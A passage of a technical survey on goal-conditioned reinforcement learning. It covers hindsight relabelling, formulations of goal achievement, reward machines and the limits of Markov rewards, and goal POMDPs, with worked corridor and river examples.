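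According to Matthews and colleagues, relabelling with goals reached later in the run is still the usual method when a goal is either reached or not. Newer algorithms such as *GCHR* (2025) build on it. But hindsight experience replay assumes that each state achieves one particular goal. Matthews and colleagues study a version of the computer game Craftax with 512 goals, such as standing next to a tree or making a diamond pickaxe, and one moment in the game can satisfy many of them. The game also generates a new world for each run, so a particular state makes little sense as a goal.

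Matthews and colleagues revive Kaelbling's idea of updating every goal after every step. Their network takes only the state as input and outputs a value for every combination of goal and action. With 512 goals, training was only 34% slower than with a single goal per step, whereas relabelling every step 512 times was 264 times slower than the new method. However, the network spreads its capacity over all the goals even when the agent needs only one. It did well on hard goals but sometimes did worse than ordinary networks on easy ones. They got the best results by using it to train a second network that takes the goal as an input.

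### What it means to reach a goal

An instruction to go to the red key can mean going there and staying, being there at noon, or getting there before noon. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three formulations that other papers often treat as interchangeable. Here, each goal g is a single state, Sₜ is the state after t steps, and τ is the step on which the agent first reaches g.

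- With a persistent goal, the agent earns 1 − γ on every step that it spends at g. Its expected total is (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ Pr(Sₜ = g), summed over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This would suit a drone that has to hover over one spot.
- With exact timing, the agent earns 1 if it is at g after exactly K steps, so its expected total is Pr(S_K = g). Catching a ball is a task of this kind.
- With an opportunity window, the agent earns γ^(τ−1) if it first arrives within K steps and nothing if it arrives later. Its expected total is E[γ^(τ−1) · 1{τ ≤ K}], where 1{τ ≤ K} equals 1 if the agent is in time and 0 otherwise. An example is getting to a shop before it closes.

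Discounting by γ is equivalent to ending the run with probability 1 − γ after each step, so the persistent-goal formula also gives the probability that the agent is at g when such a run ends. A persistent goal is therefore equivalent to exact timing with an unknown deadline. *ViSA* and *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) both use persistent goals.

The choice of formulation also determines how well an agent can score while ignoring its goal. If each of N states is equally likely to be the goal, such an agent scores 1/N on average with a persistent goal or exact timing, because the probabilities of being in each state add up to 1. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that the amount by which a score exceeds 1/N equals the average advantage of pursuing the right goal over pursuing one chosen at random. This equality fails for an opportunity window, because an agent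 can pass through many possible goals in a single walk and earn credit for whichever one applies.

### A jump and a bridge

An agent wants to cross a river. A jump takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.3, but if it fails, the agent never reaches the other side. A bridge always gets the agent across in three steps. Once across, the agent can stay there.

With a window of two steps, the jump is worth 0.3 and the bridge is worth nothing, because the agent arrives too late. Without a deadline, the jump is still worth 0.3 but the bridge is worth γ², so the bridge is better when the discount γ is above about 0.55. A persistent goal gives the same values as a window without a deadline, because an agent that arrives on step τ and stays receives a total reward of γ^(τ−1).

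Now suppose the river is narrower one step along the path to the bridge, and a jump from there succeeds with probability 0.35. For γ = 0.8 and K = 2, the three plans have these values:

| Plan | Persistent goal | Exact timing | Opportunity window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at once | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Take one step, then jump | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Use the bridge | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |

Each formulation has a different best plan. Modirshanechi and colleagues use an environment of this kind to prove that the optimal policies can differ. The first jump succeeds with probability p and the later one with a higher probability q. For K = 2, all three plans differ when γ is greater than both √p and q but less than p/q. With the numbers used here, γ has to be between about 0.55 and 0.86.

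The difference disappears in many environments. The formulations coincide if only the first step counts. If actions have no random effects, the shortest path is optimal both for a persistent goal and for a window of any length.

Even with random effects, a persistent goal and a window without a deadline have the same optimal policies, provided that the policy depends only on the state and the goal and not on the time. Modirshanechi and colleagues show this by splitting the persistent reward at the first arrival:

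J_persistent(s, g) = J_window(s, g) × [1 − γ + γ J_persistent(g, g)].

The factor in brackets covers what happens after the agent first reaches the goal. It is the same for every starting state, so the agent does best to maximize the value of its first arrival and then return to the goal, or stay there, as well as it can.

Exact timing gives the same result as a window of the same length if there is no discount and the agent can wait in any state, because an agent that arrives early can wait at the goal until step K. In the river example, the two formulations differ only because of the discount. At γ = 1, taking a step before jumping is also the best plan for the two-step window.

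Many learning methods are designed for one formulation and can perform worse under another. The simplest version of hindsight experience replay fits the exact-timing formulation best because it uses the state at the end of the run as the new goal. Contrastive methods, which learn to predict the states an agent will visit, rely on the persistent formulation.

Relabelling can also make a risky action look safer than it is. Suppose an agent whose goal is the far bank jumps in ten runs, gets across in three and falls in the water in seven. Relabelling each run with its final state adds three more successes for the far bank, while the seven failures are also recorded as successes for the goal of being in the water. The far bank now has six successes in 13 records, which raises the estimated probability of success from 0.3 to 0.46. At γ = 0.6 the bridge is worth 0.36, so the agent would jump when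 it should use the bridge. Updating every goal after every step avoids this error, because each jump then counts exactly once for each goal.

### Describing a goal by its distances

The goal also has to be put into a form that a network can use. A photograph of a tidy room can specify the goal of tidying it, but it also contains details that don't matter, such as the light from the window. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, instead describe a goal by its distance from every state. They define the distance from s to g as

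d*(s, g) = log_γ V*(s, g),

where the agent receives a reward of 1 once, when it reaches g, and there is no deadline. Arriving after n steps is worth γⁿ in this definition. Without random effects, d* is therefore the number of steps on the shortest path. In a corridor of six cells, the goal of standing in cell 5 becomes the list (4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1), and an agent can follow the decreasing numbers to the goal.

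Random effects make the distance depend on risk as well as time. If the bridge is closed and γ = 0.8, the agent's best action from the near bank is to jump, which has a value of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The far bank is then at a distance of about 6.4, although a successful jump takes only one step.

Park and colleagues prove that the list of distances always contains enough information for an optimal policy. Only the goal is at distance 0, so two different goals never have the same list. They also prove that noise in the picture of a goal doesn't change its list, under two assumptions: each observation can come from only one state, and the agent succeeds when it reaches the right state, even if its observation there differs from the picture. Two photographs of the same room in different light then give the same distances. The first assumption allows noisy observations but not ambiguous ones, so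 the theorem doesn't cover a foggy corridor in which several cells look alike.

In a large environment the agent can't list all the distances, and it doesn't know them in advance. Park and colleagues therefore train a network on recorded trajectories to approximate the values by a product φ(s) · ψ(g), the same form that Schaul and colleagues used. They keep ψ(g) as the description of the goal and give it to a separately trained policy. In a preliminary test on a puzzle with lights and buttons, they used exact distances from 64 random positions instead of learned ones. The agent learned faster and solved more puzzles than with the original description of the goal. The original description already identified the goal completely, so the gain came from a more useful form of the same information.

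They then tested the learned version on 20 simulated tasks, in which robots move through mazes, handle objects and solve puzzles. On the 13 tasks where the agent receives positions and angles rather than images, the distance-based method had an average success rate of 41%, compared with 34% for unprocessed goals and 35% for the best of four earlier ways of representing them. These figures are for one of the three learning algorithms they tried, and the distance-based method had the best average with all three. Results varied widely between tasks. The success rate rose from 35% to 60% on a task with two cubes, but fell from 47% to 31% on one where a four-legged robot dribbles a ball. When Park and colleagues added random noise to the goals in three environments, the distance-based descriptions held up better than the unprocessed ones.

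The method was best or tied for best on five of the seven tasks with images. It never succeeded on the other two, which were puzzles, and all the earlier representation methods failed on them too. A policy that received the raw goal image had success rates of 22% on one puzzle and 65% on the other. Park and colleagues suspected that the representation methods failed because they processed the goal image separately from the current one, which makes it harder to compare details. When they made the raw-image policy process the two images separately, its success rate also fell to zero on both puzzles.

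## From 1996: rewards that depend on what happened before

The agent starts in cell 1 of the corridor, which now has a door, and its goal is to touch the red key and then return to the door. The keys stay in their cells, so the state (the agent's cell and the placement of both keys) does not show whether the agent has touched the red one. In cell 2 the agent should go east on the way out and west on the way back, but the state is the same both times.

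No Markov reward on these states can express this goal, because an agent can earn the maximum under any such reward without achieving the goal. At least one optimal policy always takes a fixed action in each state, and no such policy completes the round trip. To reach the key, an agent following one must go east from every cell before it. When the agent turns back at the key, it goes east again after one step and repeats these two moves forever.

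Deadlines cause the same difficulty, because the state contains no clock. Exact timing and opportunity windows, two of the ways to define reaching a goal, depend on how many steps the agent has taken. Other goals concern the run as a whole. A cautious agent may prefer a guaranteed total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Whether a gamble is worth taking may also depend on what the agent has already earned.

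Rewards that depend on the whole trajectory so far are called history-dependent, or non-Markovian. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) agreed that a Markov reward is enough if the states contain enough of the past, but noted that such states are often hard to design by hand. In their method, the designer writes the reward in a temporal logic, and an algorithm constructs an equivalent MDP with a Markov reward.

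### Goals as sets of trajectories

Temporal logic is a language for statements about how things change over time. Its simplest statements are true or false in a single state, such as "the agent is at the door", or *door* for short. Operators turn these into statements about a trajectory:

- *next* φ is true at a step if φ is true one step later;
- *eventually* φ is true at a step if φ is true at that step or at any later one.

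The goal of touching the key and then returning to the door becomes *eventually (key and next eventually door)*. Longer sequences nest in the same way. A goal is now the set of trajectories that make its formula true. The formula *eventually key and eventually door* doesn't require the agent to return to the door, because every run in the corridor starts there and the formula is true as soon as the agent touches the key. Researchers later used sequential goals like these to test what an agent knows about its environment.

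A program that pays rewards during a run has to determine from the trajectory so far whether one is due. Bacchus and colleagues therefore used operators that look back. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997), in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, define four of them:

- *previously* φ means that φ was true one step ago;
- *once* φ means that φ is true now or was true at some earlier step;
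- *always* φ means that φ has been true at every step up to now;
- φ *since* ψ means that ψ was true at some step and φ has been true at every step after it.

With a reward of 1 for *door and once key*, the agent would receive the reward for the round trip, but also for every further step it spends at the door. The formula *door and previously ((not door) since key)* gives the reward only for the first arrival at the door after each touch of the key.

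*Language and Semantics* defines a behaviour as a set of finite sequences of states, and the agent receives the reward whenever the sequence so far is in the set. *Representing Rewards with PLTL* assigns a number to each formula, and the reward at any moment is the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true. A designer can therefore combine several goals, or assign a negative number to something the agent should avoid.

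### Reward machines

A reward machine keeps track of the relevant past with a finite automaton, a device that is always in one of finitely many states and changes state when certain events occur. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, define them by these items:

- a finite set U of machine states, with an initial state u₀, and one or more final states in which the machine stops;
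- a labelling function L(s, a, s′), which gives the event that occurs when action a takes the environment from s to s′;
- a transition function δ(u, e), the next machine state when event e occurs in machine state u;
- a reward function r(u, e), the reward for that event.

For the key and the door, the machine needs two states and a final state. The event "key" occurs when a step ends in the red key's cell, and "door" when it ends in cell 1.

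| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (key not yet touched) | key | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (key touched) | door | final | 1 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

If the red key is in cell 3, the agent can walk from cell 1 to 2, 3, 2 and 1. It receives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, for a discounted return of 0.729 at γ = 0.9. It passes through cell 2 twice, first with the machine in u₀ and then with it in u₁. If the agent can see the machine's state, it can go east the first time and west the second.

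The product of the environment and the machine is an MDP whose states are pairs (s, u). Its transition probabilities are

T̃((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = T(s, a, s′) if u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise,

and the reward for this step is r(u, L(s, a, s′)). This depends only on the current pair, the action and the next state of the environment, so the reward is Markov again, and every method for ordinary MDPs applies. The construction resembles the pairs of state and goal in a goal-conditioned MDP, except that the second part of the pair can change during the run.

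In a POMDP, the agent needs a belief over the pairs (s, u) instead of over s alone. An agent always knows u if it can observe every event, and otherwise has to infer it.

The agent can also learn about every machine state from a single step. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) describes a version of Q-learning, due to Toro Icarte and colleagues, that does this. Suppose the agent steps from cell 2 to cell 1 without having touched the key. It earns nothing, but the program can calculate that the same step would have earned 1 in machine state u₁, so it also updates the value of that step in u₁. As with hindsight experience replay, this is valid because the environment's transition probabilities do not depend on u.

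### What the extra memory costs

The product has up to |S| × |U| states. In the corridor, 72 states become 216, of which 144 still require a decision. The machine can grow quickly with the goal. If the goal is to visit ten places in a fixed order, the machine only has to count how many the agent has visited, which takes 11 states. If any order is allowed, it has to record which places the agent has visited, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

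Bacchus and colleagues give the example of a reward for achieving something within k steps of a request. For k = 5, it is enough to store the number of steps since the latest request, using six values, including one for "too long ago". A less careful design might record for each of the last five steps whether there was a request, which takes five yes-or-no variables with 32 combinations.

Their 1996 algorithm can find the smallest sufficient set of states, but it has to list them all, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the environment. The 1997 method adds variables to the description without listing the states. The resulting MDP may be larger than necessary, but a suitable planner can ignore variables that turn out not to matter. For instance, a delivery robot may earn a reward for delivering an item within five steps of the order. If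 the weather makes any attempt too risky, the planner can ignore when the order came in.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested a precise version of it, in which the environment's states are fixed and the reward must be Markov. They found tasks that no Markov reward can express in each of the three kinds they considered: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories.

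Their main example has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions. The agent starts in s₀, and both actions lead to s₁. The acceptable policies are exactly those that choose different actions in the two states. This matches the logical operation XOR, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Following the agent for two steps is enough. Let xᵢ be the reward for action i in s₀, and yᵢ the reward for action i in s₁.

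| Action in s₀ | Action in s₁ | Value with a Markov reward | Value if the second step pays 1 for two different actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x₁ + γy₁ | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | x₁ + γy₂ | γ |
| 2 | 1 | x₂ + γy₁ | γ |
| 2 | 2 | x₂ + γy₂ | 0 |

With a Markov reward, the values of the two acceptable policies sum to x₁ + x₂ + γy₁ + γy₂, and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both be better than both unacceptable ones. A reward on the whole trajectory can make them better because it can depend on the combination of actions. One bit of memory that records the action in s₀ makes this reward Markov.

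Abel and colleagues show that changing the transition probabilities or the discount would not help either. A more familiar task of the same type is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, no matter which. If going north everywhere and going east everywhere are both optimal, then so is zigzagging between the two.

Abel and colleagues also found these failures when they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small random environments. In nearly every setting they tried, no Markov reward could express some of the sets. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. A designer can check any particular case efficiently with a linear program, which either finds suitable rewards or shows that none exist. This works because the value of a policy is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the expected discounted number of visits,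 so it is linear in the unknown rewards.

### When a Markov reward is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences instead of policies. An agent, or a designer who may observe more than the agent, compares probability distributions over histories, which here are finite sequences of observations and actions. Four of their five axioms are the standard ones of expected utility theory:

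- Completeness: of any two distributions, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: the preference between A and B stays the same if each is mixed with the same C in the same proportion.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four already guarantee a utility u(h) for every history h, such that better distributions have higher expected utility. They also guarantee a history-dependent reward. If the reward for each step is the resulting change in utility, the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty one. But computing this reward may require remembering the entire past.

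A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which concerns what happens when the same step t comes before two different continuations A and B. In terms of utility, it requires

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)],

where t·A means t followed by A, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on t. An earlier step may thus shrink the difference between two continuations, but it may not reverse the difference or create one where there was none. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold exactly when a Markov reward r and a discount γ exist with u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

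The round trip in the corridor breaks the fifth axiom. Without the key, the difference in value between arriving at the door and staying away is 0. After the agent has touched the key, the difference is 1, and no discount can turn 0 into 1. The XOR task also breaks the axiom, because the first action reverses the preference between the two actions in s₁, and a discount cannot change the sign of a difference in value.

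In another counterexample from Abel and colleagues, two policies differ only in what they do in a state that the agent never reaches, and just one of them is acceptable. Bowling and colleagues exclude this example for a different reason, because their framework treats policies that produce the same histories as equally good. This restriction is reasonable if a goal concerns what happens. The XOR task and the round trip are harder to dismiss, because a designer could easily want either of them.

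The two papers are compatible. Abel and colleagues fix the states and ask which tasks a reward can express, while Bowling and colleagues describe the preferences for which a Markov reward exists. The remaining dispute is whether a goal like the round trip is evidence against Markov rewards or only evidence that the designer chose too small a state. The second answer is convincing for the round trip, because adding one bit to the state is enough to express the goal with a Markov reward.

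### How far a larger state helps

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe goals for which that answer is less convincing. In their view, a reward must rank all policies correctly, not just have the right optimum. If a task consists of a single policy with a fixed action in each state, a suitable Markov reward always exists, such as one that gives 1 for the prescribed action and 0 for any other. But in a complex environment the agent rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward should also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

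Their result on risk is that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order and the discount is at least 0.5, the total under one must equal a constant plus a positive multiple of the total under the other. This rules out the usual way of modelling caution, which is to maximize the average of a curved function of the total. With a square root, for example, a certain 5 is worth about 2.24, and an even chance of 11 or nothing is worth about 1.66. No second Markov reward can give every trajectory the square root of its original total.

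Adding the running total to the state solves this problem, because each step's reward can then be the increase in the total's square root. This requires a separate state for every possible total, and there may be an enormous number of them. Skalse and Abate note an exception for environments shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each state. The state then determines the past, so any transformation is possible. They object that a designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to construct such a reward, and that it would not carry over to another environment. This objection is weaker against adding a running total, since a program can add up rewards in any environment.

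Goals that penalize variance are harder. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. Its score is the average total minus four times the variance of the total. If it always chooses 1, the total is 1 or 2 and the score is 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. If it chooses the opposite of what it first received, the total is always 1 and so is the score. The second policy has to remember the first reward, and Bowling and colleagues observe that a larger state removes the difficulty.

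That is true of the optimal policy, but not of the full ranking. If the agent chooses 1 after a 0, and chooses 1 with probability q after a 1, its score is 1 − 1.5q + q². This falls from 1 at q = 0 to about 0.44 at q = 0.75, then rises to 0.5 at q = 1. Under any reward on trajectories, the expected reward is linear in q, so it cannot fall and then rise. Variance depends on the whole distribution of runs and can't be calculated from a single run.

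Skalse and Abate find a similar limit for agents with several objectives. If a single Markov reward ranks policies the same way as a rule for combining several rewards, that rule must be equivalent to a weighted sum. Suppose an agent collects one unit of food or water at each of two steps and wants to maximize the smaller of the two expected totals. If a weighted sum gives food weight f and water weight w, the three possible outcomes are worth 2f, f + w and 2w. One unit of each is worth the average of the other two outcomes, so it can never be the only best one.

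A reward on the whole trajectory can favor balance, but it still can't reproduce the rule's full ranking. An agent that tosses a coin and then collects only food or only water gets one unit of each on average, so the rule ranks it equal to an agent that always collects both. The rule also ranks collecting only food and collecting only water as equally bad. But the coin-tosser's expected reward is the average of those two policies' expected rewards, so a reward that makes them equally bad must make the coin-tosser just as bad. The rule violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues show that a rule that maximizes one expected total while keeping another above a threshold can too. A reward on trajectories therefore suits a designer who wants every run to be balanced, but a designer who cares about averages over many runs needs a different method.

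Modal tasks depend on what the agent could do. One example is the instruction to always be able to return to the start. Two corridors might differ only in a gate between cells 2 and 3, which locks behind the agent in one of them. Walking from cell 1 to cell 3 produces the same trajectory in both corridors but breaks the instruction only where the gate locks, so a larger memory of the past does not help. Skalse and Abate prove that for each known environment some Markov reward expresses a given modal task, but that no single reward does so in all environments if the task really depends on what is possible.

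The designer could add the missing fact, whether the gate locks, to the state, but would have to find out which states allow a return. Skalse and Abate argue that reinforcement learning is supposed to make this work unnecessary. They also point out that existing algorithms can learn some multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks directly, so an agent may be able to learn a task that has no Markov reward.

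Enlarging the state therefore works for any goal that gives each trajectory a value and ranks policies by their average value, as long as the extra memory is manageable. It does not always work for goals that depend on averages or variances in a more complicated way, or on what would have been possible.

### Unlimited, noisy and learned memory

A finite reward machine cannot express every goal that gives each trajectory a value. In a maze studied by Varricchione and colleagues, the agent must find a treasure and return by the same path in reverse. The path can have any length, so no fixed number of machine states is enough to record it. Their pushdown reward machine adds a stack, a list in which only the latest entry is accessible. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way out. On the way back, the agent must make the opposite of the latest move on the stack, which the machine then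 removes.

With four directions and up to ten moves, the stack can have about 1.4 million different contents. An agent that sees only the latest entry distinguishes only five cases, the four moves and an empty stack, which is enough for this task. In the experiments, agents that saw only the latest entry learned the task in mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells, while agents that saw the whole stack learned it only in the smallest. An agent that sees only the latest entry may do worse in tasks where the deeper entries matter.

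So far the designer has supplied the reward machine. A program can also infer it from the rewards the agent receives, but most methods assume that these rewards are exact. Corazza and colleagues, who first published their approach in 2022, use the example of a miner who must find equipment, then gold or platinum, and then the market, where prices vary. An ordinary reward machine gives a fixed reward for each event, so a program that tries to fit every price exactly builds larger and larger machines. A stochastic reward machine instead gives a probability distribution over rewards.

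Their algorithm looks for the smallest machine whose average rewards lie within a known distance of the observed ones. Two machines with the same averages lead to the same optimal policy, so the exact reward distributions don't matter. The algorithm learned the optimal policy in the mining task and a farming task, while an earlier method for exact rewards ran out of time on both. However, it requires knowing how large the noise can be, and the noise must be small enough to tell different average rewards apart.

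A machine's events may also be so far apart that the agent rarely receives any reward. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a temporal logic in which a formula can be true to a degree, so the agent receives graded feedback throughout the run.

An agent that sees only part of its environment may need to remember things that the reward does not depend on. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested this with an invisible path across a grid. A step off the path sends the agent back, but the path stays the same, so the agent has to remember which steps failed. Yet the reward is 1 for reaching a visible goal, which a reward machine can represent with a single state before the final one.

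They trained several kinds of neural network with this reward alone, and also with one of two frequent extra rewards. One paid for progress along the path and the other for re-entering cells the agent already knew. These are some of the success rates:

| Network | Goal reward only | With reward for progress | With reward for familiar cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% | 31% | 3% |
| RetNet | 16% | 75% | 7% |
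| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 67% | 2% |
| No memory | 6% | 5% | 1% |

The reward for progress helped only the networks with a memory, and the equally frequent reward for familiar cells made all of them worse. The comparison is imperfect because each reward for progress was 0.1, while each reward for a familiar cell was less than 0.001. Malegaonkar and colleagues also measured only success, so the results do not show what the networks had stored.

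In another test, each step off the path carried a penalty of 1/128. The penalty doesn't change the optimal policy, because an agent that knows the path never incurs it. But every network's success rate fell to zero, because the agents learned to stay on cells they knew were safe. When Malegaonkar and colleagues added a bonus for unfamiliar observations, RetNet reached the goal in 55% of runs.

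## From 1998: goals an agent cannot fully see

The colour-blind agent in the corridor can stand in the red key's cell without knowing it. A goal-conditioned MDP can't describe this because its agent sees the state. An ordinary POMDP allows hidden states but has only one fixed reward. Researchers first combined goals with hidden states in the simplest case, a single target.

### Goal POMDPs

A goal POMDP has a target state g in place of a reward. Barry, Barry and Aaronson (2014), in *Quantum POMDPs*, define it by the states, actions, transition probabilities, observation function and initial belief of a POMDP, with two conditions on g:

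- No action leads out of g, so T(g, a, g) = 1 for every action a.
- The agent receives a special observation in g and in no other state.

The agent looks for a policy that maximizes its probability of reaching g. The conditions ensure that it knows when it has reached g and remains certain of it. Planning methods for such problems are older than this definition. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (Bork, Katoen and Quatmann, 2022) lists several, including one from Bonet's 1998 paper, *Solving large POMDPs using real time dynamic programming*.

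The special observation looks like a strong assumption, since many agents can't recognise their goal. Bork and colleagues show that it often costs nothing. They take a POMDP with any set of goal states and change it as follows:

1. They add a copy of each goal state, with an observation that occurs only in the copies.
2. They redirect every transition into a goal state to its copy, with the same reward.
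3. They give each copy a single action, which leaves the agent where it is and earns nothing.

Every policy for the original POMDP then has a counterpart with the same expected total reward. This works because only rewards up to the first arrival count, so by the time the agent learns that it has arrived, it has nothing left to decide. For instance, the colour-blind agent can be sure of touching the red key by walking to one key and then the other. If it touches the red key first, the rest of the walk is unnecessary but doesn't lower the total.

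The construction does not cover an agent that must stop at its goal, report its arrival or go on to do something else. Such an agent can use the knowledge that it has arrived, so the problem becomes easier if the model gives the agent this information automatically.

### How hard it is to plan

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that planning for a hidden goal is undecidable in general, even if the question is only whether the agent can reach it with probability above a given threshold.

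A small example from Bork and colleagues shows how such problems can require unlimited memory. Two states look alike, and the agent starts in the first. Action α moves it to the second with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it in place. Action β earns 1 in the second state and nothing in the first. An agent that takes α n times and then β earns 1 − (1/2)ⁿ on average. Taking α once more before β always raises this average, so there is no best policy, and each improvement requires counting further. In general, a good policy may have to use the whole observation history, which has no maximum length.

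Restricted versions of the problem are easier:

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can some policy reach a given value, with no limit on the number of steps? | Undecidable |
| Can one do so if the number of steps is at most polynomial in the size of the POMDP? | PSPACE-complete: solvable with a polynomial amount of computer memory, and as hard as any problem of that kind |
| Can one do so with a given, finite amount of memory? | As hard as deciding whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers |
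| Can the agent be certain to reach the goal within some finite number of steps? | Decidable |

The last result has a simple proof, which Barry and colleagues reproduce from earlier work. If the agent must be certain of success, it matters only which states are possible, not how probable they are. A program can therefore replace each belief with the set of states that have a positive probability. With n states there are 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, and the next set depends only on the current set, the action and the observation. This makes the problem finite, so the program can try every policy. The proof relies on probabilities never being negative, which means that two ways of reaching a state can't cancel out. Barry and colleagues prove that the same question is undecidable for quantum systems, where such cancellation is possible.

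Requiring certainty within a finite number of steps is demanding. If a robot's grip fails one time in five, no finite number of attempts guarantees success, so the answer is "no" however likely the robot is to succeed.

Useful bounds can be computed despite undecidability. Bork and colleagues explore a finite part of the belief MDP. Wherever the exploration stops, they use the value of some simple policy, so the estimate is never too high. The method handled POMDPs with tens of thousands of states, and most of its estimates were less than 10% off. A refinement that shifts probability between nearby beliefs took longer and generally did not improve the results.

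Further exploration can bring the estimate as close to the true value as desired. If the true value is above the threshold, the program will eventually confirm this. If it is not, the program may search forever, and no program can decide every such case.

### Who can check success

A goal can concern the hidden state, the agent's observations or its belief. Suppose the red key is in cell 5 and the blue key is in cell 6, and the colour-blind agent has walked to cell 5. It sees one key in its own cell and another in the next, and it assigns each a probability of 1/2 of being the red one.

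| Goal | About | Reached? | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be in the red key's cell | the state | yes | someone who sees the state |
| See a key in your own cell | the observation | yes | the agent, or anyone who has its observations |
| Be certain where the red key is | the belief | no | the agent, or anyone who can compute its belief |

For the goal about the state, the agent can only calculate its probability of success, which is the sum of b(s) over all goal states s. In this example, the sum is 1/2. Only an outside observer, such as the program running a simulation, can determine whether the agent has succeeded.

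A goal about observations is easy to check, but the agent may satisfy it in a state the designer did not intend. In cell 6 the colour-blind agent would also see a key in its own cell. A photograph used as a goal has the same weakness if the only test is whether the agent's view matches it.

To check whether an agent has met a goal about its own belief, an outsider needs the agent's observation history, its initial belief and a model of the environment. A belief that meets the goal may still be wrong. If the goal is to be 95% sure where the red key is, an agent that has a correct model and stops at that threshold may be wrong about one time in 20. An agent with an incorrect model may be wrong far more often.

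Murphy (2026), in *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL*, considers an agent that chooses its own goals and decides when to declare one finished. The framework that Murphy extends tests success on the true states before and after an action, which an agent in a POMDP can't do. Murphy's agent instead estimates the degree σ, between 0 and 1, to which it has satisfied the goal. While it continues, it receives the ordinary reward r. If it declares the goal finished, it receives

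σr + (1 − σ)r_min,

where r_min is the penalty for a false declaration. With r = 1 and r_min = −4 this equals 5σ − 4, so a declaration is worth more than nothing only if σ is above 0.8.

The agent has to learn σ from something other than its own estimates, because it learns nothing by training σ to match itself. Murphy lists four possible sources: a label from the environment, an observation that proves success, information that arrives later, and a belief computed from a model. The belief is available at every step, but the model's errors carry over to it, so it can't show that the model is wrong about what counts as success.

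### The 2023 definition

Grislain and colleagues wanted to vary an agent's goal and its sight independently, because they were building a program that teaches agents without knowing either. They define a goal-conditioned POMDP as M = (S, A, T, G, R), where:

- S is the set of states;
- A is the set of actions and G the set of goals, both shared by all the environments they consider;
- T: S × A → S gives the next state, with no randomness;
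- R: H × G → ℝ gives the reward for a trajectory and a goal, where H is the set of all finite sequences (s₀, a₀, …, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).

An agent is a pair L = (g, v), with a goal g in G and an observation function v: S → Ω that gives exactly one observation in each state. Different agents can have different sets of observations Ω. The same observation functions are available in every environment, so "sees the five by five cells in front of it" can describe an agent in a small grid or a large one.

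The agent also has a belief b over a set of candidate states. This set must include every state in S, because Bayes' rule can never give a positive probability to a state that is left out. All agents share a policy, which chooses an action based on the agent's goal, observation function, belief and latest observation. A program given this policy and the agent's goal, observation function and initial belief can simulate the agent in any of the environments.

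In the corridor, pairing each of the two goals with each of the three kinds of sight from the earlier example gives six agents, all in one environment.

### Sight as part of the agent

For a single agent, this definition adds little, because M with one fixed v is an ordinary goal-conditioned POMDP. It is useful for comparing two agents, because they share an environment by definition and we can ask what each would learn from the same trajectory. If the observation function were part of the environment, agents with different observation functions would have different environments, and we would have to add that the states, transitions and rewards are identical, as in Blackwell's comparison of two POMDPs.

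When a single robot has one set of sensors, it is simpler to make the observations part of the environment. *Nonprehensile Planar Manipulation through Reinforcement Learning with Multimodal Categorical Exploration* (Del Aguila Ferrandis, Moura and Vijayakumar, 2023) does this for a robot arm that pushes a box across a table. Each goal is a target position and orientation for the box. The robot observes where the box and its own pusher are, with some noise, but not the box's velocity or the contact forces. To make up for this, the policy receives either the last ten observations or the output of a neural network with a memory. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026), which treats sequences of goals, also puts the observation function in the environment.

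| Definition | Observation function | Transitions | Reward depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grislain and colleagues | part of the agent, deterministic | deterministic | the trajectory and the goal |
| Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues | part of the environment, random | random | the state, the action and the goal |
| *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* | part of the environment, deterministic | random | the state, the action and the next state |

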